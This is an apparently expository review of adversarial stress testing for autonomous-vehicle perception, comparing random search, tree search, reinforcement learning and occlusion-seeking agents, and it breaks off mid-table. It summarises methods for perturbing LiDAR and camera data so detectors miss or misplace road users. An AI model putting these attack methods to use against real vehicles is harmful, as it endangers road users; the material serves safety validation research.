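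One baseline was random search with the same number of attempts. The other was a targeted attack that removed the LiDAR points the detector relied on most, which it found using the detector's internal features.

| Method | Rain (mm per hour) | Scenes with a failure | Observations before the failure |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random search | 5–15 | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| Tree search | 5–15 | 31.7% | 8.6 |
| Random search | 20–40 | 25.1% | 12.2 |
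| Tree search | 20–40 | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Targeted attack | none | 69.1% | 5.8 |

In heavy rain, tree search found failures in 63 scenes and random search in about 31, a difference too large to be chance. In lighter rain, tree search found failures in 39 scenes and random search in 27, or 36 and 27 when the researchers counted only forecasting failures. Either of these smaller differences could plausibly be luck. Tree search took 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60.

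All the failures in the table were tracking failures, because the tracker usually failed before a bad forecast could develop. The researchers don't report how many of these vehicles the tracker lost and how many it put in the wrong position. So in heavy rain, anywhere from 0 to 63 scenes could have had a vehicle missing from the list.

On average, the failures that tree search found in heavy rain involved removing only 0.04% of the LiDAR points on the vehicle in question. If that percentage is right, most of the damage probably came from shifted or false points, not from a vehicle vanishing from the data. The targeted attack removed 8.1% of the vehicle's points, and the researchers consider such aggressive disturbances unlikely in the real world.

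A simpler test on one vehicle shows why an adversary that looks for likely failures may avoid misses. The vehicle was turning left and gradually disappearing behind something else. The adversary could remove any of its LiDAR points, each with a probability of 0.1. If a sequence removes $n$ of $m$ points, its probability is

$$0.1^n \times 0.9^{m-n},$$

so each additional point makes it nine times less likely. The targeted attack removed 112 points over the whole sequence, and the detector never found the vehicle. Tree search removed only 15, all from the front of the vehicle and all at one step. The detector still found the vehicle but reversed its heading, and the forecast sent it in the opposite direction.

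The formula makes removing 15 points about $10^{93}$ times as likely as removing 112, but it assumes that the LiDAR loses each point independently. When a van drives in front of a car, it hides most of the car's points at once, so a complete miss is far more likely than the formula gives. An adversary whose model included such obstacles might well have chosen a miss.

The ego vehicle doesn't respond to any of these failures, because the scenes are recordings. In one scene, the car beside the ego vehicle accelerates straight ahead, but the rain makes it appear to turn into the ego vehicle's lane. The researchers expect such an error to cause unnecessary braking, which is a different danger from driving into someone. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives a further reason not to judge danger from recordings. When its experiments disturbed the live sensor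 data of a full-size autonomous vehicle, some disturbances that seemed mild on recorded data caused lane departures or collisions, while others that badly affected the perception software had little effect on the driving.

### Choosing when to disturb the camera

An adversary may also have to decide when to disturb the sensors. Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022), in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, studied simulated vehicles that find a target with the widely used detector YOLOv5 and follow it by keeping it in the centre of the camera image. Their adversary alters the images so that the detector loses the target or reports it in the wrong place. It uses reinforcement learning to choose where to lead the vehicle, and a separate learned rule to choose at each moment whether to disturb the image.

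That rule predicts how well a disturbance would work on the detector at that moment, and leaves the image alone if the prediction is poor. The researchers wanted the disturbances to be harder to notice, so they wanted fewer of them. Each collision rate here comes from 50 episodes:

| Setting | Collisions, no disturbance | Collisions, constant disturbance | Collisions, selective disturbance | Time disturbed when selective |
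|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drone approaching a car | 0% | 76% | 52% | 55% |
| Driving among cars and trucks | 0% | 36% | 20% | 43% |
| Following a car | 0% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Following a car in traffic | 6% | 2% | 10% | 50% |

Selective disturbance caused fewer collisions than constant disturbance in two settings and about as many in the third. In traffic, the percentages correspond to one, three and five collisions, so they are weak evidence. Collision rates are also an imperfect measure, because the adversary was usually rewarded for moving the vehicle away from its target or to one side. By that reward, selective disturbance was at best marginally better, and it was much worse among the cars and trucks.

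Timing the disturbances reduced the number the adversary needed but did not make them more dangerous. When the vehicle was following a car, the adversary caused as many collisions as before while disturbing fewer than three quarters of the images.

The researchers did not test whether the choice of moment mattered by disturbing the same share of images at random times. The closest comparison in their results is with another decision rule, which tended to disturb the images when this was less likely to work. Among the cars and trucks, it disturbed them slightly more often than the main rule (49% of the time) but caused 4 collisions instead of 10. This suggests that timing matters, but with so few collisions the difference could be chance.

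The main rule also ignores how close the vehicle is to a collision. A good time for Motional's jaywalker to go undetected is when the car no longer has room to stop, whether or not a detector would be easy to fool then. Yoon and colleagues tested timing based on the detector's weaknesses, so their results don't show how much an adversary gains by waiting for a dangerous moment.

### When learning finds failures that cheaper search does not

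Random search has one great advantage, which is that there is nothing to train. If a proportion $p$ of random runs ends in a failure, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np},$$

so about $3/p$ runs give a 95% chance. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured $p$ for a simulated car with sensor noise in four versions of an intersection. In the easiest version, one run in about 1,300 failed, so random search needs about 4,000 runs. In the hardest, one run in about 690,000 failed, which means about 2 million runs. The four measurements kept a computer cluster busy for three weeks.

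Whether 2 million runs are too many depends on the simulator's speed. Warner and colleagues needed 26 hours for 2,000 random runs, or 47 seconds per run. At that speed, 100,000 runs would take 55 days. None of their 2,000 runs produced a collision, but that result is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 0.15%. A longer random search might therefore have found a collision, though reinforcement learning found hundreds in nine hours.

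The cross-entropy method falls between random search and reinforcement learning. It draws a batch of random disturbances, keeps the most dangerous, fits a simple probability distribution to them, and draws the next batch from that distribution. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) compared it with adaptive stress testing using deep reinforcement learning, giving both the same number of simulations. Reinforcement learning did no better on a driving task with errors in another car's measured position and velocity. After training, 85.1% of the runs it generated ended in a failure, compared with 87.7% for the cross-entropy method.

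In a simulated spacecraft landing on the moon, however, the cross-entropy method found no failures, while 91.2% of the runs generated by reinforcement learning ended in failure. The adversary must choose 400 numbers in the landing task, compared with 96 in the driving task, and failures are about 360 times rarer. With the budget of 100,000 simulations, random sampling would produce on average about 20 failures in the driving task and 0.06 in the landing task. Without failures to learn from, a method needs another way to tell which harmless runs came close to failure. It must also represent a long, precise sequence of errors, which a simple distribution does badly.

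A reinforcement learning agent needs a suitable design to outperform random testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated an experiment in which reinforcement learning, combined with a search for many kinds of failure at once, had outperformed random testing. The repetition didn't confirm that result. The researchers then designed a deep reinforcement learning agent better suited to the task, and it did outperform random testing.

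Training settings can matter just as much. Warner and colleagues tried different learning rates, which set how much the network changes after each batch. At their usual rate, the adversary caused a crash in 96% of runs. At a rate about three times higher or six times lower, it caused a crash in 3%. A developer who tried only one of those poor settings might have concluded that the truck was fairly safe. A trained adversary that finds few failures is therefore weak evidence of safety, unless the developer has checked that the same training can find a known fault.

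The adversary also needs a reward that guides it before it finds its first crash, and the penalty for distance usually provides that guidance. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) removed the penalty from the crosswalk task in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. Without it, the reward discourages the adversary from finding a crash, because until it finds one, it can only improve its reward by behaving normally.

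Both tree search and deep reinforcement learning failed to find collisions in the hard versions of this task. Go-Explore, a biased random tree search that needs less computation than deep reinforcement learning, did find them. It stores moments from earlier runs, picks one, replays the actions that led to it, and tries something new from there. It is more likely to pick moments that have a high estimated reward or that it has rarely explored.

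An adversary that injects missed detections would probably face a mild form of the same problem, even with a reward for closeness, because gaps in detection that are short enough for the tracker to bridge don't reduce the distance to the car. A search that returns to promising moments and tries longer gaps from there may suit this task better than ordinary policy training.

Once any method has found a collision, deep reinforcement learning can find a more likely version of it. Koren and Kochenderfer used the backward algorithm, which starts training a few steps before the collision and gradually moves the starting point back towards the beginning of the run. The network therefore learns only the last few disturbances at first, which is much easier than learning the whole sequence. This produced a more likely version of every collision they had found, including those from tree search.

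*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* uses the same algorithm to find a failure in a low-fidelity simulator, which takes less compute, and then uses that failure as a starting point for the search in a high-fidelity one. In one test, the low-fidelity version had no tracker, so the vehicle reacted directly to the noisy measurements. The adversary found a collision in that version after 112,000 steps. It then took 2,750 more steps to find one with the tracker switched on, starting from the earlier collision and the trained network. Training from scratch with the tracker took 44,800 steps.

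The two-stage search used more steps in total, so it saves time only if a step in the fast simulator takes less than about 38% as long as a step in the slow one. Simulation with injected misses should easily be fast enough. A developer could use injected misses to find which gaps in detection lead to a crash, then run the detector only around the times of those gaps to see whether it produces such a gap by itself.

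## What do experiments show when the adversary can only move?

A simulated pedestrian who can't alter the sensor data can still avoid detection by standing behind something that blocks the sensors. Suppose a car travels at 12 m/s past a parked van, and the car's sensor moves along a line 2 metres from the van's side. A jaywalker waits a metre beyond the far end of the van. When the sensor is 12 metres from that end, the van hides him unless he is within about 2.2 metres of the line. If he walks into view at that moment, he is 13 metres ahead and needs 0.8 seconds to get in front of the car. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, the car needs 18 metres to stop, so it hits him at 7.7 m/s even if the detector reports him in the first frame where he is visible.

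To use cover, the agent only has to learn when to walk, and Motional's patent describes rewarding it for approaching cover. Making a detector overlook someone in plain view is harder without printed patterns or sensor interference. The agent would have to find a distance, angle or partly hidden position where the detector's score falls below the threshold, and stay there until the tracker loses the agent.

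### AdvSim changes one vehicle's path

*AdvSim* comes closest to testing this with a real detector. Wang and colleagues changed how one vehicle moves in recorded traffic, simulated the matching LiDAR data, and ran complete driving systems on that data, so any missed detections occur at the sensor level. They used 4,362 six-second scenes from North American cities.

The search sets the adversarial vehicle's starting state, then its acceleration and change of steering at each step. The resulting path must be physically possible and must avoid both the other road users and the path that the human driver took in the recording. The ego vehicle therefore always has at least one safe path, which rules out crashes that no driver could have avoided.

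The search looks for the path with the highest cost,

$$L = \ell_{\text{IL}} + \sum_t \ell^{\,t}_{\text{col}} + \sum_t c^{\,t}_{s},$$

where $\ell_{\text{IL}}$ measures how far the ego vehicle's plan departs from the human driver's path, $\ell_{\text{col}}$ measures collisions with any road user, and $c_s$ measures lane violations and harsh driving. No term measures detection, so a missed pedestrian adds to the cost only if the plan gets worse.

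Wang and colleagues also tried minimising the distance to the ego vehicle, which is similar to Motional's reward. With P3, one of the four driving systems they tested, 13.5% of plans then ended in a collision, compared with 8.5% in the original scenes and 32.0% with their own objective. One reason may be that some of AdvSim's collisions involve a road user other than the vehicle it moved. For example, a bus can contribute to a collision by hiding a pedestrian from the ego vehicle, but a reward based only on the bus's own distance to the ego vehicle doesn't encourage this.

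They compared five search methods on P3:

| Method | Runs of the driving system | GPU hours | Plans with a collision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 0.06 | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 1.33 | 23.3% |
| NES | 400 | 0.33 | 19.1% |
| Random search | 100 | 0.08 | 14.7% |
| Bandit-TD | 100 | 0.08 | 14.6% |

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how the cost depends on the path, then tries the path that looks most promising. NES and Bandit-TD use trial runs to estimate which small changes would raise the cost. (The 28.5% is probably the same result as the 32.0% above, because the other measurements in the two rows are identical.)

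All five methods use black-box optimisation to search over trajectories, and none trains a policy. Each search produces one fixed path for one scene, so the adversary can't react if the ego vehicle does something else. AdvSim therefore provides no evidence on whether a trained agent would find more failures.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, later compared AdvSim with Learning-to-Collide, which uses reinforcement learning to choose where road users start and how fast they move. Across eight kinds of scenario in CARLA, AdvSim caused collisions in 41.7% of runs and Learning-to-Collide in 40.1%, but AdvSim needed only about a third as much computing time. The comparison measured collisions rather than missed detections, but the results suggest that reinforcement learning has no automatic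 advantage when the adversary only has to plan one encounter.

### Did the detector fail in AdvSim?

AdvSim made all four driving systems collide more often:

| Driving system | Collisions, original | Collisions, altered | Detection score, original | Detection score, altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IL | 20.4% | 25.2% | – | – |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% | 81.7 | 72.7 |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% | 83.5 | 75.2 |
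| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% | 64.9 | 63.2 |

IL turns sensor data and a map directly into a path, so it has no detection score. P3's score measures how well it maps occupied space and isn't comparable with the other two. The average collision rate rose from 13.9% to 32.8%, an increase of about 136%. Wang and colleagues report an increase of over 200%, perhaps because the new rate is more than 200% of the old one.

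They don't report what share of the collisions began with a missed road user. That share seems to have been small for P3, since its detection score fell by only 1.7 points while its collisions almost quadrupled. But Five AI's search caused crashes even when perception scores were excellent, so a small average fall doesn't rule out a few decisive misses.

The scores of NMP and PLT fell by 8 to 9 points, but some of that fall may come from vehicles they detected slightly out of place rather than missed. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between the reported box and the true box is at least 70% of the area they cover together. If a detector places a 1.9-metre-wide car 35 centimetres too far to one side, the detection counts as wrong, even though the planner still receives it. The LiDAR points on the moved vehicle are also simulated, so part of the fall may come from imperfect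 simulation. Testing the detectors on simulated points with the vehicle on its original path would separate the effect of the simulation from the effect of the new path.

The detection scores cover only vehicles, although some of the published examples involve pedestrians. In one, PLT's planned path runs into a vehicle and two occluded pedestrians at a crossroads. This is probably AdvSim's closest equivalent to the hidden jaywalker, but we can't tell from one example how often such collisions happen.

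The collisions also depend on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Each system received one second of LiDAR data and planned the next five seconds, with no chance to correct the plan. A bus that hides a pedestrian two seconds into the plan has no effect, because the system is no longer receiving data. A system that replans would avoid some of these collisions. Even in the original scenes, up to a fifth of the plans ended in a collision.

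The scenes caused the most collisions in the system the search had designed them for. P3 collided in 32.0% of its own scenes but in only 6.8% to 14.0% of those designed for the other systems. A bus that blocks the LiDAR's view blocks it for every system that uses the same data, so failures caused mainly by occlusion should transfer between systems more often than this. But the scenes designed for P3 did make all three other systems collide more often than the original scenes did, so some of these failures may have a more general cause.

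### Views that confuse a detector

A road user can change how it looks to a camera by turning or coming closer. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020) studied the effect of such changes in still pictures. It first appeared in 2018, before most of the experiments described here.

They rendered objects of 12 kinds, such as cars, bicycles and chairs, and ran the detector YOLOv3 on the pictures. Their adversary chose eight properties of each picture, including the camera's distance and angle and the direction of the light. To train it, they rendered 20,000 random pictures of each kind of object and kept the 100 settings that most reduced the detector's confidence in the correct class. They then trained a generative adversarial network to produce similar settings. In this method, one network produces examples and another tries to tell them from the training data.

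With an extra round of training, 80.5% of the adversary's pictures lowered the detector's confidence to 0.3 or less. Bayesian optimisation achieved this in 56.1% of pictures and random settings in 45.7%. For bicycles, the rate rose from 13.3% with random settings to 65.8%. (The random pictures used for training had an average rate of only 37.1%, a larger gap from 45.7% than chance would explain, so the baseline is uncertain.)

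The experiment shows that an adversary can learn which views a detector handles badly. It is less clear whether a road user could present those views to a car. The detector was most often wrong about objects seen from above, at the front or rear, and a car's camera rarely has that view of another car. Low confidence in the correct class can also mean that the detector reported the object under a wrong label, so the planner would still have something to avoid. None of the 12 classes was a person, and nothing moved. A crossing cyclist might present a bad angle for only a few frames, and a tracker could keep estimating the cyclist's position during them.

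In a separate test with a simulated car, the adversary changed the weather and the position of the car's camera. Small changes to the camera's position made the car fail, but a pedestrian could not make those changes.

### A trained car at a junction

In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) trained a moving adversary by reinforcement learning. Three cars met at a T-junction in CARLA. Two were under test, trained to drive straight across using camera images. The third, the adversary, was supposed to turn left and could affect the other cars' images only by appearing in them.

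Sharif and Marijan trained two versions of the adversary. The reward for the first was

$$r^{\text{collision}}_t = (D_{t-1} - D_t) + \frac{F_t}{10} + 5\,C_t + 0.05\,O_t,$$

where $D_t$ is apparently the distance left to its destination, $F_t$ is its speed, $C_t$ counts collisions with vehicles and other objects, and $O_t$ counts departures from the road and the lane. The other version had the same reward without the collision term:

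$$r^{\text{off-road}}_t = (D_{t-1} - D_t) + \frac{F_t}{10} + 0.05\,O_t.$$

This version is rewarded for driving quickly to its destination and for leaving its lane on the way, but not for harming the other cars. It still caused more collisions than the adversary trained to collide.

The cars under test then trained further with one of the adversaries present. The error rates here are averages over 50 episodes and seem to give the share of each episode spent in error, not the share of episodes with a crash:

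| Measure | No adversary | Collision reward | Collision reward, retrained | Off-road reward | Off-road reward, retrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hitting cars, car 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Hitting cars, car 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Leaving the lane, car 1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Leaving the lane, car 2 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| First collision, car 1 | – | 60 s | 92 s | 13.8 s | 15.2 s |
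| First collision, car 2 | – | 28 s | 114 s | 14.5 s | 14.2 s |

Retraining with the off-road adversary reduced collisions with cars by more than 80%, but the first collision still happened after about 15 seconds. The cars seem to have learned to recover from a crash rather than avoid one. Sharif and Marijan also mention recovery as a reason for the improvement.

Retraining with the collision-seeking adversary made collisions with cars more common, although the collisions started later. Sharif and Marijan suggest that the cars couldn't learn to escape an adversary that deliberately ran into them. If so, training against an adversary that is good at causing crashes may be a poor way to teach cars to avoid them.

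Some of the improvement may also come from extra practice. The cars had trained for 610 episodes before they met an adversary and for 306 more with one present. Afterwards, car 2 left its lane less often than it had with no adversary. Training another pair for 306 episodes without an adversary would have shown how much improvement comes from practice alone.

In AdvSim, training P3 on altered scenes reduced its collision rate in such scenes from 32.0% to 17.7%, while training it on difficult unaltered recordings reduced the rate to 21.1%. About three quarters of the gain therefore didn't require an adversary.

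### Why these collisions cannot be blamed on perception

The cars in Sharif and Marijan's experiment use end-to-end driving, in which one neural network turns each camera image into a driving command. They don't produce a list of detected objects that would show whether they missed the adversary. A collision could mean that the network failed to detect the adversary, detected it but produced a bad command, or had no way to avoid it.

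The cars could plausibly have failed to detect the adversary, because the images are only 84 by 84 pixels. If the camera covers 90 degrees, a car 1.8 metres wide and 30 metres away is about 2.5 pixels wide. But the cars had also never encountered an adversary during their original training, so they may have detected a car on the wrong side of the road without having learned how to respond.

A tester could narrow this down by erasing the adversary from the recorded images and running the network again. If the command changes, the network must have registered something. If not, it may still have registered the adversary without acting on it, as Alpamayo-1.5 seems to have done with obstacles.

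### Hiding behind other vehicles

Experiments on occlusion more directly test the case of a hidden jaywalker. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) cites research showing that up to about a third of fatal pedestrian accidents in Germany involve someone crossing where something obstructs the view.

*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle to recorded traffic and controls when it comes into view and when it would reach the ego vehicle. PDM-Closed, a planner that chooses among several proposed paths, hit 59.1% of cyclists who appeared one second before the expected contact and 5.5% of those who appeared three seconds before. The cyclists who appeared later also moved faster, so the difference isn't due to the shorter warning alone.

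To measure the effect of visibility, Ma and colleagues made the obstructing vehicles transparent and repeated 61 encounters with pedestrians. In each, a search through 1,316 manoeuvres had found no way to avoid the pedestrian after he appeared, but had found one if he was visible earlier. PDM-Closed collided in 83.8% of these encounters with normal visibility and in 53.5% with transparent vehicles. Hiding the pedestrian therefore made collisions more frequent, but many would have happened anyway.

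*Automated Generation of Dynamic Occlusion-Caused Collisions* describes a way to generate crashes in which one moving vehicle hides another. Its test for such crashes keeps only those that disappear when nothing blocks the view. Ma and colleagues applied the test to 515 candidates, and 56 passed. In 35 of those 56, the ego vehicle could still have avoided the collision after the road user appeared, so a better planner could have helped despite the occlusion.

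Ma and colleagues also tested GOOSE and SEAL, two programs that train adversarial vehicles by reinforcement learning. Starting from hidden positions, these caused collisions in 9.2% and 12.5% of tests, compared with 34.1% for OnCue. The comparison favours OnCue, because Ma and colleagues chose tests in which it had already succeeded, and neither GOOSE nor SEAL was built to account for visibility.

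They then trained a planner, LatentDriver, on examples of safe responses to hidden road users. It collided in 23.7% of avoidable encounters, compared with 78.4% after training on ordinary drives alone. But it also drove more cautiously when no one was hidden, covering 58 metres in eight seconds instead of 71.

An agent that wants to stay in a blind area must also get there unseen. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, accept a hidden road user only if it could have reached its position without crossing space that the ego vehicle had already seen to be empty. Checking 20 earlier frames instead of one ruled out 18.5% of the hiding places. They then searched for the path that leaves the ego vehicle worst off after its best response:

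$$\min_{\tau_h}\, \max_{\tau_e}\, J(\tau_e, \tau_h).$$

In six of eight recorded scenes, researchers found a hidden vehicle that would hit the ego vehicle on its planned path but that the ego vehicle could avoid by responding well. In the other two scenes, they found none. A trained jaywalker who walks to his hiding place during the simulation meets the condition of being unseen in earlier frames only if he starts out of view. If he starts in view, a good tracker may still have a record of him.

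To block the view of someone else, an agent has to stay near the line between that person and the ego vehicle. Liu and colleagues adjusted the paths of four background cars with this in mind. If the ego vehicle is at $e$, the person at $a$ and the background car at $b$, the car's distance from that line is

$$\frac{|(b-e)\times(a-e)|}{\lVert a-e\rVert}.$$

The distance is also zero when the car is behind the ego vehicle or beyond the person, where it does not hide the person. Another part of the objective keeps the car near the ego vehicle, but this only partly solves the problem.

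With the full objective, 82.0% of runs ended in a collision. The rate was 79.4% without the part that blocks the view and 80.2% without the part that keeps the cars' movements smooth. Both drops are small, and smoothness has nothing to do with visibility, so these results are weak evidence that the blocked view caused many collisions.

*I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) inserts vehicles at random and keeps the arrangements in which they hide another road user. It counts a vehicle as hidden if too few simulated rays reach it. OnCue and the search by Tan and colleagues also calculate lines of sight to decide when to inject a miss, so they can't reveal when a detector overlooks someone who is half visible.

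### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a moving road user by reinforcement learning and measured how often a detector misses it. Sharif and Marijan trained the adversary but had no detections to count. Wang and colleagues ran real detectors, but they used a search method other than reinforcement learning and rewarded bad plans rather than missed detections. A company may have run such an experiment without publishing it.

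The gap may exist partly because researchers usually test perception and driving separately. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) says adversarial tests of perception use individual frames, while tests of planning need whole scenarios. *Acceleration method for generating perception failure scenarios based on editing Markov process* (2024) says existing methods for causing perception failures mainly alter images or LiDAR points. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) combines reinforcement learning, a camera and a pedestrian hidden by a parked vehicle, but it trains the ego vehicle rather than the pedestrian, which follows a preset pattern.

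The amount of computing required probably doesn't explain the gap by itself. AdvSim's 75 runs took 0.06 GPU hours, or about 3 seconds each. At that rate, 100,000 training episodes would take about 80 GPU hours. The real figure might be ten or twenty times higher, because each AdvSim run uses only one second of LiDAR data and a closed-loop simulation couldn't reuse the background as AdvSim does. A company that develops driverless cars could still supply that much computing.

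In such an experiment, the agent could choose only its movements, and a real detector would process simulated sensor data at every step. The researchers would need to count misses when the agent is in plain view separately from those caused by occlusion. They would also need to compare the trained agent with pedestrians who move at random and with a search like AdvSim's, using the same number of simulations for each.

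## Would the failures found in simulation occur on real roads?

A simulator can produce crashes that would never happen on a road, so that engineers spend their time on faults in the simulator, or it can miss crashes that would happen. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these false alarms and false confidence. It reviews 235 studies that measure or try to narrow the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 of them used more than one kind of measurement, for example by comparing both the sensor data and how the car drove. The review also cites experiments in which only some of the failures found in simulation occurred on the matching physical vehicle.

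Training an adversary makes false alarms more likely. If the simulator is badly wrong in one situation out of a thousand, random tests rarely reach that situation, but a trained agent may return to it in every episode, because a crash caused by a simulator error earns the same reward as any other.

### How often does a real detector lose someone?

The agent in Motional's patent can go undetected at any time. Its crashes are evidence about real roads only if the developer measures how often the real detector fails to detect people, for how long and at what distance, and limits the agent to similar gaps.

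*CoPEM* (2022) divides a model of perception errors into two parts. One determines whether the vehicle detects an object, and the other determines the errors in the object's reported position and other properties. Both vary with the conditions, so the vehicle can detect objects straight ahead more often than objects at the edge of the sensors' view. According to *PEM* (2023), these conditions include distance, occlusion, and the object's size and speed. Colour and material can also matter, because LiDAR works less well on dark surfaces. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an existing sensor model whose probabilities of missing an object come from real sensor data.

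A miss rate alone is not enough, because it doesn't show how long the gaps last. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses a Markov chain with two states, detected and missed. If a detected object has a chance $p$ of dropping out at each step, and a missed one has a chance $q$ of returning, then the share of time it is missing and the average length of a gap are

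$$\frac{p}{p+q} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\Delta t}{q},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. Suppose two detectors run ten times a second and each misses a pedestrian 10% of the time. If the first detector's misses are independent, only one gap in 100,000 lasts 0.6 seconds or more. If the second detector's gaps last half a second on average, about a third of them do.

The researchers tried miss rates from 0 to 100% and average durations of up to 10 seconds, running each setting at least 30 times. These tests show which gaps in detection the planner can handle, but the developer still has to find out which of those gaps the detector produces.

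*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) illustrates how much the duration matters. In its highway tests, the car ahead sometimes vanished from the ego vehicle's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. In the Markov model with ten steps a second, 6% of gaps last longer than 0.4 seconds if the average gap is 0.2 seconds, and 41% do if the average is 0.5 seconds. A developer who guesses the average wrongly could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the number of dangerous gaps.

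Developers can get these measurements from recordings of real drives, like those Motional already searches for misses, but the measurements will leave out any pedestrian whom the offline system also misses. The bigger problem is having too little data. If 1,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians contain no gap of 0.6 seconds, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% of encounters. Dividing those encounters into five distances, three light levels and three degrees of occlusion leaves about 22 for each combination. If none of those 22 contains such a gap, the rate for that combination could be as high as 13%.

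Even rough measurements would let the developer discard crashes that need a two-second gap in daylight at 5 metres and concentrate on those that need a short gap behind a parked car.

### Does simulated sensor data cause the same misses?

Sensor-level misses don't require a model of the gaps, but they depend on how closely the simulated images or LiDAR points resemble real ones, and small differences can matter. If a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives a half-hidden pedestrian a score of 0.45 in simulation but would give him 0.55 on the road, it misses him only in simulation. An adversary that searches for low scores will find many cases like this.

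*How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) measured the difference between simulated and real data for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. Detectors trained only on data from the CARLA simulator did poorly on real data. Accuracy rose almost linearly as the share of real training data increased. On that trend, replacing all of the simulated data with real data would raise mean average precision, a standard score between 0 and 1, by about 0.115.

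This is good evidence that simulated data differs from real data in ways that matter to a detector. But a developer looking for missed detections is in the opposite situation, because the detector was trained on real data but runs on simulated data. It might do better or worse there than on the road. The researchers also note that the gap may vary between tasks and types of network, so the figure shouldn't be applied to LiDAR.

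A more direct test is to record the same scene in reality and in simulation. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) collected 800 camera images and 800 LiDAR point clouds in each of three settings: simulated perception, a mixture of real and virtual, and the real world. It compared the images pixel by pixel and measured the distances between matching LiDAR points. These comparisons show where the simulation differs from reality, but not whether the difference would make a detector miss someone. A slight change in brightness across a whole image may not affect the detector, while losing six LiDAR points from a distant pedestrian may be enough to hide him. Running the detector on both versions and comparing its scores would be a better test of whether the difference matters.

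The strongest evidence against this doubt comes from simulators built from recordings. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) reconstructs recorded scenes as large numbers of small, soft-edged blobs of colour, from which it can quickly produce new images. The researchers replayed 50 recordings in which the car followed another vehicle or another vehicle cut in. In one version, the planner received the perception results from the original drive, and in the other it received results from perception software running on simulated sensor data. The car's path drifted from the original by nearly the same amount in both, over average distances of 110 metres for following and 180 metres for cut-ins.

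The simulated sensor data added little error to the driving in these scenes. A small drift in the car's path doesn't rule out extra missed detections, though, because a tracker can fill short gaps in detection without changing the path. The scenes were also ordinary traffic, close to what the sensors had recorded. A trained jaywalker would go to unusual places, where the simulator would have to generate more of the sensor data without a close recording.

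Real-world checks of missed detections are rare and small. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes two real drives, at 10 and 25 mph, towards a stop sign that a person partly blocked. The researchers saw late detections like those in some of their CARLA tests, and concluded that the simulation accurately reflects real perception. Two drives can show that such errors also happen outside the simulator, but are too few to show that they happen as often as they do in it. A developer who has found a sensor-level crash in simulation could recreate the scenario on a closed track, with a dummy in the jaywalker's place, and repeat the drive enough times to estimate how often detection fails.

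### Would a real road user behave like that?

Even if the perception error is realistic, the road user's behaviour may not be. An agent rewarded for collisions may swerve into the side of the autonomous vehicle or cut in just one metre ahead of it, and a developer learns little from either.

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, discourage this through the reward. They used reinforcement learning to train a car on a simulated three-lane highway, and divided the road ahead of the ego vehicle into three regions. In the danger region, the ego vehicle can't avoid a collision by braking, even if it reacts instantly. Their formula for the length of this region simplifies to

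$$d_{\text{danger}} = \frac{(v_e - v_a)^2}{2a},$$

where $v_e$ and $v_a$ are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the agent, and $a$ is the ego vehicle's strongest braking, which they set at 4 m/s². If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the agent at 22, the region is 8 metres long. The boundary region beyond it allows for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, during which the ego vehicle may still be accelerating, and ends at about 12 metres. Here the ego vehicle can avoid a collision, but only if it brakes hard straight away.

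At each step, the agent's reward is

$$r_t = P_d S_d + P_b S_b + P_s S_s,$$

where $S_d$, $S_b$ and $S_s$ are the areas of the agent's car that lie in the danger, boundary and safety regions. The weights $P$ are meant to reflect how likely a real car is to be in each region, but Yang and colleagues did not measure them. They judged that this would take too much traffic data, and deliberately raised the weight of the boundary region to make the tests more demanding.

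They compared this reward with three common measures of danger, using 1,000 test runs for each. They counted a collision as valid if the ego vehicle ran into the other car, and invalid if the other car ran into the ego vehicle:

| Reward based on | Collisions | Valid collisions | Average distance at cut-in | Average time from cut-in to collision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
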